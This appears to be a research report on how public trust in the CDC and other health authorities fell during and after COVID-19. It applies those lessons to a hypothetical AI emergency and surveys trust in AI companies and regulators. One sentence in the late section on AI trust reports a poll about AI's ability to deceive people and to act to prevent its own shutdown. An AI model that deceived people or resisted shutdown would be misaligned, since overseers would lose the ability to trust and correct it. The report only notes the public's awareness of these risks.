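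The research group RAND polled more than 2,000 Americans in May 2020 and most of them again in October (HealthDay News, 2021). Their trust in the CDC fell from 7.6 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale. Trust in the postal service rose by 0.8 points over the same period, and trust in the federal emergency agency rose by 0.3, so the CDC's fall did not simply reflect a loss of trust in the federal government as a whole. But the first round of the poll came after the mask reversal and could not capture any immediate loss of trust. The later fall must have had other causes too, unless people were slow to react to the reversal.

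When officials change their advice, they can look incompetent or dishonest. To prevent this, *From perception to action in public health emergencies* recommends that they explain the evidence behind each revision. In a randomised trial reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), an official who had sounded certain lost more trust after contrary evidence appeared than one who had admitted doubt. The reversal on masks was probably one of many modest losses of trust. By 2022 Americans were complaining of "too many" conflicting recommendations, which suggests that these losses built up over time.

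### Leaders who broke their own rules

On 22 May 2020 two British newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had broken lockdown rules. He had travelled 420 kilometres to a family estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Other officials had broken the rules too, but Cummings was the first who did not promptly apologise and resign.

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020), a letter in *The Lancet*, measured the consequences using 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales. Participants rated their confidence in their own government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. In England, confidence began to fall on the day the story broke and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement. It had not recovered by mid-June.

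The researchers made two comparisons to rule out other explanations. People in Scotland and Wales, who rated their own devolved governments, showed no similar loss of confidence. Confidence in the health service and in supplies of food and medicine did not fall either. These comparisons make the affair the best-documented cause of lost trust during the pandemic.

The size of the affair's effect on trust is less certain. The Reuters Institute recorded a fall of 23 percentage points between April and August, but that period also includes the end of the rally and an unpopular decision on 10 May to start reopening England. The affair probably accounted for well under 23 points. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that trust was already lower in England and called the affair a possible "last straw". The effect on behaviour is even less clear. Over the next three weeks, compliance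 with the rules in England fell further behind compliance in Scotland and Wales, but England was also relaxing its rules sooner.

Later scandals fit the same pattern. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, which followed opinion in England after the first wave, found that trust fell when politicians and their advisers were breaking the rules, and when ministers departed from scientific advice or lifted restrictions while cases were rising. Trust rose during the vaccination campaign.

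### Unpublished evidence and unexplained differences

Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry, an independent panel that reported in October 2024, found that governments rarely published the advice behind their restrictions or the evidence that the restrictions were working. People took this as a sign that the government did not trust them to understand the information. The prime minister also secretly took on the health portfolio and four others. A separate inquiry judged that this had undermined public confidence, although he never used the health minister's powers.

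Early in a crisis, people may tolerate a lack of candour. *Trust and transparency in times of crisis* reports an online survey in Britain in April 2020, in which only about 36 per cent of respondents thought the government mostly told the truth. Yet almost all respondents supported enforcing the restrictions. Secrecy may do more damage later, when people begin to ask whether the sacrifice is still necessary, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony.

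Australians told the COVID-19 Response Inquiry that differences between states had made them distrustful. State leaders closed their borders without consulting one another and sometimes gave contradictory explanations or none. The inquiry accepted that different local risks could justify different rules.

Britain's governments diverged publicly in May 2020, which allows a partial test of how such splits affect trust. Fancourt and colleagues found that confidence fell in England after the government announced the reopening, but not clearly in Scotland or Wales, whose leaders kept their lockdowns and called England's plan premature. Divergence therefore does not hurt every authority equally. People may compare their own government with the others and lose confidence in it if it seems more careless.

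### Mandates

The claim that mandates did the most harm to trust comes mainly from what people told inquiries. In the Australian COVID-19 Response Inquiry's public consultation, compulsory restrictions, especially compulsory vaccination, emerged as the biggest cause of damage to trust. The inquiry also blamed mandates, and a feeling that nobody could question them, for a later fall in voluntary vaccination to dangerously low levels. But participation in the consultation was voluntary, and people who had lost a job over a vaccine had more reason than most to take part. The consultation shows that mandates badly damaged some people's trust, but not that they mattered more than other causes across the whole population.

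New Zealand's Royal Commission examined vaccine mandates twice, with different commissioners. Its first report, in November 2024, found that some vaccine requirements had been too broad and had lasted too long, harming families and social ties. Its second, *Whitiki Aotearoa* (March 2026), drew on 31,000 submissions. According to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*, the commissioners still considered mandates a valid tool, but one to use with great care.

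The commissioners also had data showing that by July 2024, almost 25 per cent of education workers who had declined vaccination were out of work, compared with 11 per cent of those who had been vaccinated early. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap. But ministers had assumed that people would return to their jobs once the mandates ended, and the commissioners found a "striking" lack of monitoring. In another case, technical advisers said that the risk did not justify requiring two doses for workers under 18. Their advice never reached ministers, and the mandate covered some 12- to 17-year-olds in education.

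Surveys suggest that compulsion mattered most to people who had already lost trust. SteelFisher and colleagues found that 76 per cent of those with no trust in the CDC thought its restrictive recommendations went too far. Among people who trusted it somewhat, the only reasons a majority gave for not trusting it more were political influence and conflicting advice. But the CDC mostly issued recommendations, and a survey about the governments and employers that imposed mandates might have produced a different result.

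The German figures are also unclear. Zoch and Wamsler conclude that strict policies help explain the decline in trust in the pandemic's second year. Adding infection rates and time spent under restrictions to their model shrank the estimated decline from 0.09 to 0.05 points, but the new estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and no single restriction had a clear link with trust that year. Mandates probably damaged trust severely among a minority and much less in the average person.

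### Fatigue and blame

*A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* (Bollyky and Petersen, 2024) describes pandemic fatigue as exhaustion from the accumulated burdens of complying and from constantly changing information. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) studied it in seven European countries and the United States in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*. According to a later paper's summary of their results, in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, fatigue grew with time, with the strictness of the rules, and when the epidemic became less severe.

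That last result creates a problem for a successful authority, because restrictions that keep infections low also remove the visible reason for the restrictions. Australia's inquiry likewise warned that the more effective restrictions were, the more distrust they could cause.

Fatigue affected people's political attitudes as well as their willingness to follow health rules. Aarhus University reports that it led people to support protests and worry about their political rights, and that loneliness was an especially strong source of fatigue. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* followed individuals in four Western democracies. When a person felt more burdened, their support for the political system fell and their belief in misinformation rose. Because the study compared each person with themselves over time, stable differences in personality or politics cannot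 explain the link, but a bad mood that affected both answers could.

Many people also turned against those who refused to cooperate. Bollyky and Petersen cite research from rich and poor countries in which vaccinated people were more inclined to exclude the unvaccinated from family gatherings. Politicians used moral language to justify rules that fell mainly on the unvaccinated. People who had declined the vaccine felt pressured and discriminated against, and those who already had little trust in the authorities lost more of it. Some had declined because of a medical condition, bad experiences with health services or memories of earlier safety scandals, so calling them all selfish was inaccurate as well as insulting. The harm would barely change the national average for trust because it fell on a minority, but that minority was the group the authorities most needed to persuade.

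### Partisan conflict and misinformation

Americans most often gave political influence as the reason for their lower trust in all three kinds of health agency. The RAND poll shows a partisan divide. Trust in the CDC fell by 0.8 points among likely Trump voters and by 0.3 among likely Biden voters, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Every Picture Tells a Story*. Trust fell in both groups, so party conflict made the loss larger but was not its only cause. Partisanship explains less in Britain, where Weinberg found that dissatisfied supporters of the governing party lost trust at least as readily as everyone else.

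Six in ten people with lower trust in the CDC objected to private-sector influence. An AI regulator would find it hard to avoid the same complaint, because much of what it knew about a faulty system would come from the company that built it.

Misinformation is the cause whose effect is least certain. Bollyky and Petersen cite an estimate that just 12 accounts were responsible for up to 65 per cent of vaccine misinformation on mainstream social media. The estimate measures how concentrated the supply was, but not how many people it persuaded. Fatigued and distrustful people were also more likely to seek out misinformation, so it was partly a result of lost trust.

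### In defence of the authorities

Some of the measures that reduced trust also saved lives, so an authority that avoided every unpopular decision might have kept more trust but let more people die. The Australian COVID-19 Response Inquiry credits the early border closure and national lockdown with protecting Australians in the first wave. New Zealand's second set of commissioners judged their country's response among the best in the world. They thought the long Auckland lockdown of 2021 could probably have ended somewhat sooner, but The Spinoff reports that they noted letting the Delta variant spread freely would also have caused economic and social harm.

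The amount of trust lost also depends on the starting point. A decline that looks dramatic when measured from April 2020 often disappears when measured from before the pandemic. Italians' trust in their political institutions was roughly back at its 2019 level by October 2022, and *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*, a review, cites British research in which almost all indicators of trust and unity had returned to their earlier levels by September 2020. But *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* (Melchinger, Omer and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence in the CDC from February 2020, before most of the rally, and still found a 26 per cent fall by mid-2022.

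The Australian COVID-19 Response Inquiry concluded that the public is unlikely to accept many of the pandemic measures again. The warning deserves attention, but Australian planners made a similar prediction before 2020. They left strict controls out of their pandemic plans because they believed people would not obey them, yet most people obeyed when governments imposed them. People could comply again if they faced a frightening new danger. They might be harder to persuade in an AI emergency, because most of those asked to switch something off might not be able to see the danger.

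### Early signs and the matching mistakes in AI

The weights in this table are rough judgments based on the evidence above. The mistakes in the last column are invented, and most use the earlier example of a three-day shutdown of faulty AI agents.

| Cause | Likely weight and main evidence | Early sign | Matching mistake by an AI developer or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the rally | Much of the fall from the 2020 peak in Europe; repeated surveys of the same people | Trust drifts down without any scandal | The regulator plans for months of restrictions because the public approved in the first week |
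| Reversed advice | Moderate, and cumulative; stated reasons and one experiment | People quote old advice back at the agency | The developer insists that the fault affects only its own agents, then reports that it has spread and does not explain the error |
| Leaders breaking rules | Sharp, lasting at least weeks; survey with comparison groups | Colleagues defend the offender | The developer keeps its own agents running during the shutdown |
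| Unpublished evidence | Uncertain; mostly testimony | Requests for the underlying advice go unanswered | The regulator cites a confidential test and releases no summary |
| Unexplained regional differences | Uncertain, probably small; mostly testimony | Neighbouring authorities contradict one another | Two countries order shutdowns of different lengths for the same fault and give no reasons |
| Mandates | Severe for a minority, smaller on average; consultations and surveys | Hardship cases pile up and nobody counts them | The order covers agents that cannot carry the fault, and stays in force after the repair |
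| Fatigue | Moderate, growing with time; repeated surveys | Compliance slips as the danger recedes | The regulator orders a third shutdown in a year without saying what would end it |
| Moral condemnation | Strong among those who refuse; a review of several studies | Leaders describe refusers as selfish | Officials call every firm that stays online reckless, including those running essential services |
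| Partisan conflict and misinformation | Large in the United States, less clear elsewhere; polls | Trust in the agency splits by party | A minister announces the technical findings in place of the regulator and uses them to attack opponents |

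## Whether trust in health authorities recovered

Trust in the CDC, the US public health agency, never returned to its level of early 2020. It stayed roughly flat from 2021 to 2024 and then fell again, this time mostly among people who had trusted the agency throughout the pandemic. Local health departments did better, and most Americans still trust their own doctor. In Finland, opinion of the national health institute improved during the pandemic, while opinion of the health ministry fell and then recovered.

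### The American polls side by side

Only two of the main American series include a measurement from before the virus was spreading widely in the country. The polling company Gallup has asked people since 2003 how good a job the CDC is doing (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*). Melchinger and colleagues first measured confidence in the agency in the first week of February 2020. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, has a result from the start of the pandemic, but its later questions were about a different subject.

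The other two series on the CDC began later. The one from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) starts in April 2021, and the one in *One Year In* (2026), from the de Beaumont Foundation and Harvard's public health school, starts in February 2022. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) reported on doctors and hospitals rather than the CDC.

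| Series | What people rated | Answers counted as trust | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Adkins | The job the CDC is doing | Excellent or good | About 600 in 2026, by telephone | 64% (2019), 40% (2021), 40% (2024), 31% (2025), 26% (September 2026) |
| Melchinger and colleagues | Confidence in the CDC | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 672 to 856, online volunteers | 82% (February 2020), 68% (May 2020), 56% (June 2022), 60% (September 2024) |
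| KFF | The CDC's information on the new virus (2020) or on vaccines (2026) | A great deal or a fair amount | 1,426 in 2026, random | 85% (2020), 47% (January 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether the CDC's information is trustworthy | Very or somewhat confident | 1,496 to 1,941, random, mostly the same people each time | 75% (April 2021), 72% (September 2024), 61% (August 2026) |
| Harvard and de Beaumont | The CDC's health recommendations | A great deal or somewhat | 1,430 to 4,208; random in 2026 | 74% (February 2022), 77% (March 2025), 50% (spring 2026) |
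| Perlis and colleagues | Whether doctors and hospitals do what is right | A lot | 443,455 over 24 rounds, online volunteers | 71.5% (April 2020), 40.1% (January 2024) |

The CDC had already lost much of its support before the series that begin in 2021 or 2022. Those series show little change until late 2024, but this doesn't mean that the pandemic did little harm to the agency's reputation. In the surveys by Melchinger and colleagues, the agency lost 26 points, 14 of them by May 2020, before there were vaccines or mandates. The four-point rise between 2022 and 2024 was too small to distinguish from chance. Gallup's rating of the agency was 40 or 41 per cent in every poll from 2021 to 2024.

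The agency's Gallup rating had recovered from an earlier fall. It dropped from 60 per cent in 2013 to 50 per cent in 2014, the year Ebola reached the United States, then rose to 66 per cent by 2017. It made no similar recovery in the three years after 2021.

### Why the results differ

In September 2026 only 26 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job, but a month earlier 61 per cent had told Annenberg they were confident that its information was trustworthy. Both results can be right, since a person may think an agency is badly run and still believe what it publishes. Gallup's question is closer to a rating of performance, so Annenberg's is the better guide to whether Americans would heed a warning.

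Measured trust also depends on what the question is about. KFF's president, quoted in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* (2026), compared the 85 per cent who trusted the CDC in 2020 with the 47 per cent who did in 2026. KFF's polling dashboard shows that the first figure was for information about a new virus and the second for information about vaccines, on which many people already had firm opinions. The comparison probably overstates the fall, but not by much, since only 51 per cent trusted the CDC when KFF asked about health information in general in mid-2026.

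Whether trust in doctors collapsed depends on which answers count as trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix* (2026) reanalyzed the data behind the study by Perlis and colleagues. Before 2023, the share of people with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals fell by 22 points, but the share with at least "some" fell by only 6, so most people who stopped answering "a lot" had moved down to "some". Trust in the CDC fell by nearly 20 points by either measure.

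That single step may still affect what people do. Perlis and colleagues found that, compared with people who had no trust in doctors and hospitals, the odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19 were about five times higher among people with a lot of trust and two and a half times higher among those with some, after adjusting for age, income and similar factors. The CDC also lost strong supporters while its overall figure held steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (2026) shows that the share who were "very confident" in the CDC fell from 36 per cent in April 2021 to 29 per cent in September 2024.

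Perlis and colleagues had by far the most respondents, but their sample may not have been representative, because it came from volunteers on commercial online panels. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population on age, education and other traits, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as a greater suspicion of institutions among people who take surveys for rewards. In August 2022, the researchers also changed their question from trust to handle the COVID-19 outbreak to trust to do "what is right" in general. Answers to the two versions were strongly correlated, but their averages could still differ. Annenberg made a similar change, tested it by giving each version to a random half of its sample, and found no significant difference.

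In December 2025, a reporter asked Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about falling trust in his agency. Makary pointed to the decline in trust in doctors that Perlis and colleagues had found, implying that Americans were losing faith in medicine as a whole. The Annenberg researchers replied that trust in doctors had been fairly flat since 2023 in both sets of data, while trust in the federal agencies fell in 2025.

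None of the series shows the CDC regaining its early 2020 standing, and every series on the agency that continued into 2026 shows a further fall.

### A second fall

Polling by Harvard and de Beaumont found that trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 77 to 50 per cent between March 2025 and spring 2026. The share with "a great deal" of trust fell from 38 to 12 per cent. Trust dropped from 92 to 34 per cent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 per cent among independents, but rose slightly among Republicans, from 63 to 67 per cent.

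Ratings of the CDC fell first among Republicans. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who rated the agency's work as excellent or good fell from 70 per cent in 2019 to 16 per cent in 2021. It was still 19 per cent in 2024, when the Democratic share was 65 per cent. By September 2026 the Democratic share had fallen to 20 per cent and the Republican share had risen to 32 per cent.

The second fall had little to do with COVID-19. In February 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, became health secretary, which gave him authority over the CDC and the FDA. The CDC's director was fired that August, and its chief medical officer resigned. In January 2026 the agency cut the number of diseases for which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 68 per cent of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced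 federal health recommendations too much, and 61 per cent that the agencies had cut programmes too far. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) reports that only 38 per cent thought the recommendations followed the best available evidence.

Kennedy had predicted that the new vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard about it, 53 per cent told KFF that it made them trust the federal health agencies less, and 14 per cent said it made them trust the agencies more. Even among supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement, about as many said they lost trust (27 per cent) as gained it (28 per cent).

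Part of the fall reflects a wider loss of confidence in the federal government. CIDRAP's *Polls show Americans have lost confidence in federal government, public health leaders* describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that counted only people with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust, a stricter standard than most surveys use. The share who trusted federal information about health care fell from 26 per cent in 2024 to 16 per cent in the summer of 2026. Trust in federal information about jobs fell by the same amount, from 25 to 15 per cent, which changes to vaccine policy can hardly explain.

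It is also unclear whether Republicans now trust the CDC more than Democrats do. They lead by 33 points in the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, but its question about the CDC came after two others that referred to the periods before and during the Trump administration. In *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg center, says this order makes partisan answers more likely. Gallup finds a Republican lead of 12 points, but it asks about the job the agency is doing, which invites a judgment of its leaders. In KFF's mid-2026 poll, which asked about reliable health information, Democrats still trusted the CDC slightly more, at 58 per cent against 49 per cent of Republicans. The steep fall in trust among Democrats is clear, since KFF recorded it too. The share of Democrats who trusted the CDC on vaccines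 fell from 88 per cent in September 2023 to 55 per cent in January 2026.

### Trust that depends on who is in charge

The timing of these swings suggests that they are only partly explained by people trusting an agency when their own party runs it. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll of March 2025, about two months after the presidency changed hands, 92 per cent of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations. Annenberg, which mostly re-interviews the same people, did find that confidence in the CDC slipped from 72 per cent in September 2024 to 67 per cent in early February 2025, before the new leaders had done much. But it fell another six points by December, as those leaders replaced officials and revised the agency's advice. Many Democrats seem to have waited to see what the CDC would do before deciding whether to trust it.

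Republicans' answers are also hard to explain by party loyalty alone. Their Gallup rating of the CDC rose by 13 points with their own party in charge, but it was still less than half its 2019 level. KFF found no clear change in their answers on vaccines between September 2025 and January 2026. The CDC lost Republicans' trust during the pandemic and Democrats' trust five years later, and it has regained little among Republicans. In January 2026 only 44 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans had at least some confidence that federal health agencies base their decisions on science.

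In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people had significantly more confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. Some of the trust that the CDC has lost may therefore return if its leadership changes. Brian Castrucci, who heads the de Beaumont Foundation, told Grabenstein that it remains to be seen whether Republican support would drop further under another Democratic president, in which case a change would only shift the distrust back to Republicans.

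An AI regulator with politically appointed leaders would face the same risk. In the example of the faulty AI agents, a 15-point loss of trust could be enough to let the outbreak grow, and the CDC lost 27 points in a year without any new pandemic. Such a loss would also differ by party, so compliance could be adequate among the governing party's supporters and far too low among its opponents. A plan based on last year's poll of the regulator's credibility might be out of date.

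### Local health departments and family doctors

Local and state health departments also lost trust after 2025, but less of it. Between the two latest Harvard and de Beaumont polls, trust in local departments' recommendations fell from 82 to 70 per cent and in state departments' from 80 to 66 per cent. These departments answer to local and state governments, so the change of federal leadership did not replace the people running them. Some of the distrust of the federal government still seems to have spread to them.

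Local health departments are the only clear case of an American health body regaining public trust after the pandemic, and the evidence comes from a single study. Melchinger and colleagues found that confidence in local departments had fallen by 2022, then rose 19 points over the next two years to end 6 points above its February 2020 level. Confidence in state departments remained well below its starting level. The 19-point rise is surprising because confidence in most other bodies hardly changed, and each survey included only about 850 people, so the finding needs confirmation from another series of surveys.

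People's trust in their own doctors has been the steadiest of all. In the Annenberg surveys, 87 per cent of adults were confident in their own doctor, nurse or other provider in August 2026, compared with 88 per cent in September 2024 and between 82 and 87 per cent in 2021 and 2022. KFF's latest figure is 86 per cent, with large majorities in both parties. As trust in the CDC fell, it went from 16 to 26 points below trust in personal providers in the Annenberg data.

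Perlis and colleagues found much less trust partly because they asked about "physicians and hospitals" in general. People may like their own doctor and still distrust the medical industry. When the researchers asked 200 people with little or no trust why they felt that way, 35 per cent said that doctors and hospitals put money before patients, and 27.5 per cent described negligent or poor care.

Professional bodies have kept more trust than the government too. Grabenstein describes a March 2026 Annenberg poll in which roughly three quarters of the public or more trusted each of the American Heart Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Medical Association. About six in ten trusted the CDC. Jamieson observes that people rarely had to choose between the CDC and these groups in the past, because their advice was the same.

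### Recovery in other countries

Finland's health institute, THL, gained trust during the pandemic. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, surveyed between 1,044 and 1,151 Finns five times from April 2020 to March 2022, asking how well various bodies had handled the crisis. The odds that a person gave THL a good rating doubled over the two years. For the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, the odds had fallen by nearly 30 per cent by October 2020, after the government had hesitated to recommend masks. They stayed low through spring 2021 and were back at their original level by March 2022. The first survey probably caught part of an early rise in trust, in which case the ministry's recovery was stronger than it looks.

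THL had changed its advice on masks and suspended one vaccine over reports of blood clots, so reversals do not always reduce trust. The researchers suggest that Finns trusted science enough beforehand to see changing advice as normal. Also, no major party opposed vaccination. A less flattering explanation is that THL argued for looser restrictions than the ministry in the autumn of 2021, which a tired public may have welcomed. The surveys also did not follow the same people, and sceptics may have become less willing to take part.

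Party loyalty mattered in Finland too, and more for ratings of the ministry than of the institute, THL. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the odds of rating the ministry well were about 3.5 times as high among supporters of the prime minister's Social Democrats as among supporters of the National Coalition, a mainstream opposition party. For THL, they were about 1.7 times as high. An expert body at some distance from ministers may therefore keep more trust among opposition supporters, although the comparison covers only one country and one government.

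In China, trust in physicians rose markedly during the pandemic, according to a large study cited by Perlis and colleagues. It had been low beforehand, and official messages presented doctors as leading the fight against the virus. The American experience also looks unusual compared with that of Italy and Germany, where trust in institutions more broadly was close to its pre-pandemic level by 2022.

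### Whether people still took the advice

Distrust of the CDC has not turned most Americans against vaccines. In the spring of 2026, 77 per cent said that parents should have to vaccinate their children for school, within the range of 74 to 79 per cent recorded between 2021 and 2025. KFF found that 81 per cent were confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe. There are signs that confidence is weakening, as the share who consider childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 70 per cent in 2022 to 57 per cent in 2026. But that share was 54 per cent in 2019, so the pandemic years may have been the exception.

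People's opinions don't always predict their behaviour. In the summer of 2025, about one in six parents told KFF and the *Washington Post* that they had skipped or delayed at least one childhood vaccine, even though large majorities considered the main ones safe. Rudisill, Linvill and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2020 and 2023 for *Trust or money?* (2025) and found that those who trusted the health-care system were more inclined to get a flu vaccine and an annual check-up. That system includes the doctors people still trust, which may be why the CDC's troubles have not had a larger effect. None of these polls recorded what people did during an outbreak in 2025 or 2026, so they cannot show whether the second fall in trust made anyone less likely to comply.

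Childhood vaccination is also an easy test for a distrusted agency, because parents have heard the same advice for decades from doctors, schools and relatives, and can follow it without trusting the CDC. In early 2020, few people had an independent view of the new virus, and family doctors relied on the agency for information. A sudden fault in AI agents would be closer to early 2020, because users would have no long-standing advice to follow, and the people they would normally ask, such as their company's technicians, would be waiting for the same announcement.

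## How far AI developers and regulators are trusted now

Only about a quarter of Americans say they trust the leaders of AI companies, and two thirds have little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. These answers are a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency, because pollsters have mostly asked how people feel about AI and the businesses that sell it. The effect of a warning depends on whether people believe the particular developer or agency that issues it, and few pollsters have asked about that.

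### The autumn 2026 polls

Most of the recent figures come from the United States, where several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks before the November elections. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies. Given four possible answers, only 3 per cent chose "a lot", while 45 per cent chose "none at all". A September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, described in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), asked whether the companies had done enough to prevent serious harm. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that when the Associated Press and NORC asked about politicians, the largest group trusted neither party. Ludwig's *Key finding* (2026) reports that in November the Pew Research Center found less confidence in tech leaders than in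 any other group it asked about.

The poll question that comes closest to measuring credibility was asked in the spring, when the polling company Morning Consult gave people a list of statements about American AI companies and asked which they agreed with. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that 12 per cent agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Attitude measured |
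|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | US adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Worry |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times, September | US adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | Dislike |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | US adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they have not | Worry and distrust of companies |
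| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none | Trust in companies |
| Pew, in Ludwig, November | US adults | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interests | 33% confident | Trust in companies |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults from a random panel | Which party would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither | Trust in politicians |
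| Morning Consult, in Laughlin, 6 May | 1,048 US adults | Whether AI companies' leaders are credible and trustworthy | 12% agree | Closest to credibility |

Even the last question is about leaders in general, as is *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), which YouGov asked Americans in November about the heads of major AI companies. Neither question shows whether people would believe a specific warning.

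Many people also have no opinion of the AI companies that might have to warn them of an emergency. When Morning Consult asked in March and April whether people trusted individual AI brands to do the right thing, 73 per cent had no opinion of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, while 17 per cent trusted it at least somewhat and 9 per cent did not. For OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, 44 per cent had no opinion, 32 per cent trusted it and 23 per cent did not. More people trusted each brand than distrusted it, but Quinnipiac found that people without much trust in AI leaders outnumbered those with it by three to one.

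Several differences between the two polls could explain this. Morning Consult offered "don't know" as an answer and asked about brands, which people may associate more with a useful product than with an executive. Quinnipiac also asked months later, after a summer of bad news about AI models. Still, an emergency could be the first time a large share of the public thought about whether to believe Anthropic.

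### Worry, dislike, distrust and disbelief

People can worry about AI without having an opinion of the companies that develop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people, though they want to slow development, not stop it. Using AI often doesn't seem to remove the worry. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48 per cent of daily AI users described themselves as worried, compared with half of Americans overall. The share who were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

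Dislike of AI is a judgment of the technology as a whole. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's June survey, for instance, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports a more even split in early October, with 46 per cent favourable and 45 per cent unfavourable. A month earlier, 42 per cent were favourable and 51 per cent unfavourable.

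Low trust in the companies does not always mean that people expect harm or deceit. In May, 28 per cent of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that untrustworthy people run the AI companies and 12 per cent agreed that the leaders are credible, so at least 60 per cent endorsed neither statement. Some of them probably had no view, and others may have just ticked few boxes. A regulator or developer can win over someone with no opinion more easily than someone who expects to be lied to.

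The polls contain little direct evidence that people disbelieve the companies' warnings, and some results suggest that they believe them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll, taken after warnings from industry figures, in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. So most of the public shares the executives' best-known fear, even though most of it doesn't trust the executives. But people may have got that fear from scientists, journalists or films, and someone who believes that AI is dangerous in general may not believe that a particular agent has a fault today. The level of fear also depends on how pollsters ask. In Morning Consult's list, only 20 per cent agreed that there is a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation.

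AI companies may find it harder to convince people that their products are safe than that something is wrong with them. In May, 33 per cent of Americans agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns, and only 13 per cent agreed that they are upfront about the limits and risks of their products. A developer that reported a fault in its agents would be telling people something they already half expected. If it announced three days later that the agents were safe again, many would suspect it of saying so to win back customers.

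Many people could not judge a message about an AI emergency for themselves. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could assess its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. Many might turn to someone they know instead. According to Fortune (2025), a poll by the public relations firm Edelman found that people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI.

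### Trust in the regulators

Americans trust the government on AI slightly less than they trust companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Morning Consult asked whether institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share of people who said no from the share who said yes. The federal government scored −28, AI companies −14 and people's own employers −6.

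Confidence in the government also depends on which party holds office, as trust in the CDC does. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent, while the share among Democrats rose from 54 to 74 per cent. Opinion of AI companies became more partisan. Distrust of them fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats, which left the national figure unchanged.

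Polls show low approval of President Trump's handling of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults disapproved in the AP-NORC poll. *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 26 per cent of registered voters approved in a November Reuters/Ipsos poll.

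These judgments are all about politicians or the government as a whole. The United States has no federal AI regulator with a reputation of its own, and experience with health agencies suggests that people might trust such a regulator's career scientists more than its political leaders.

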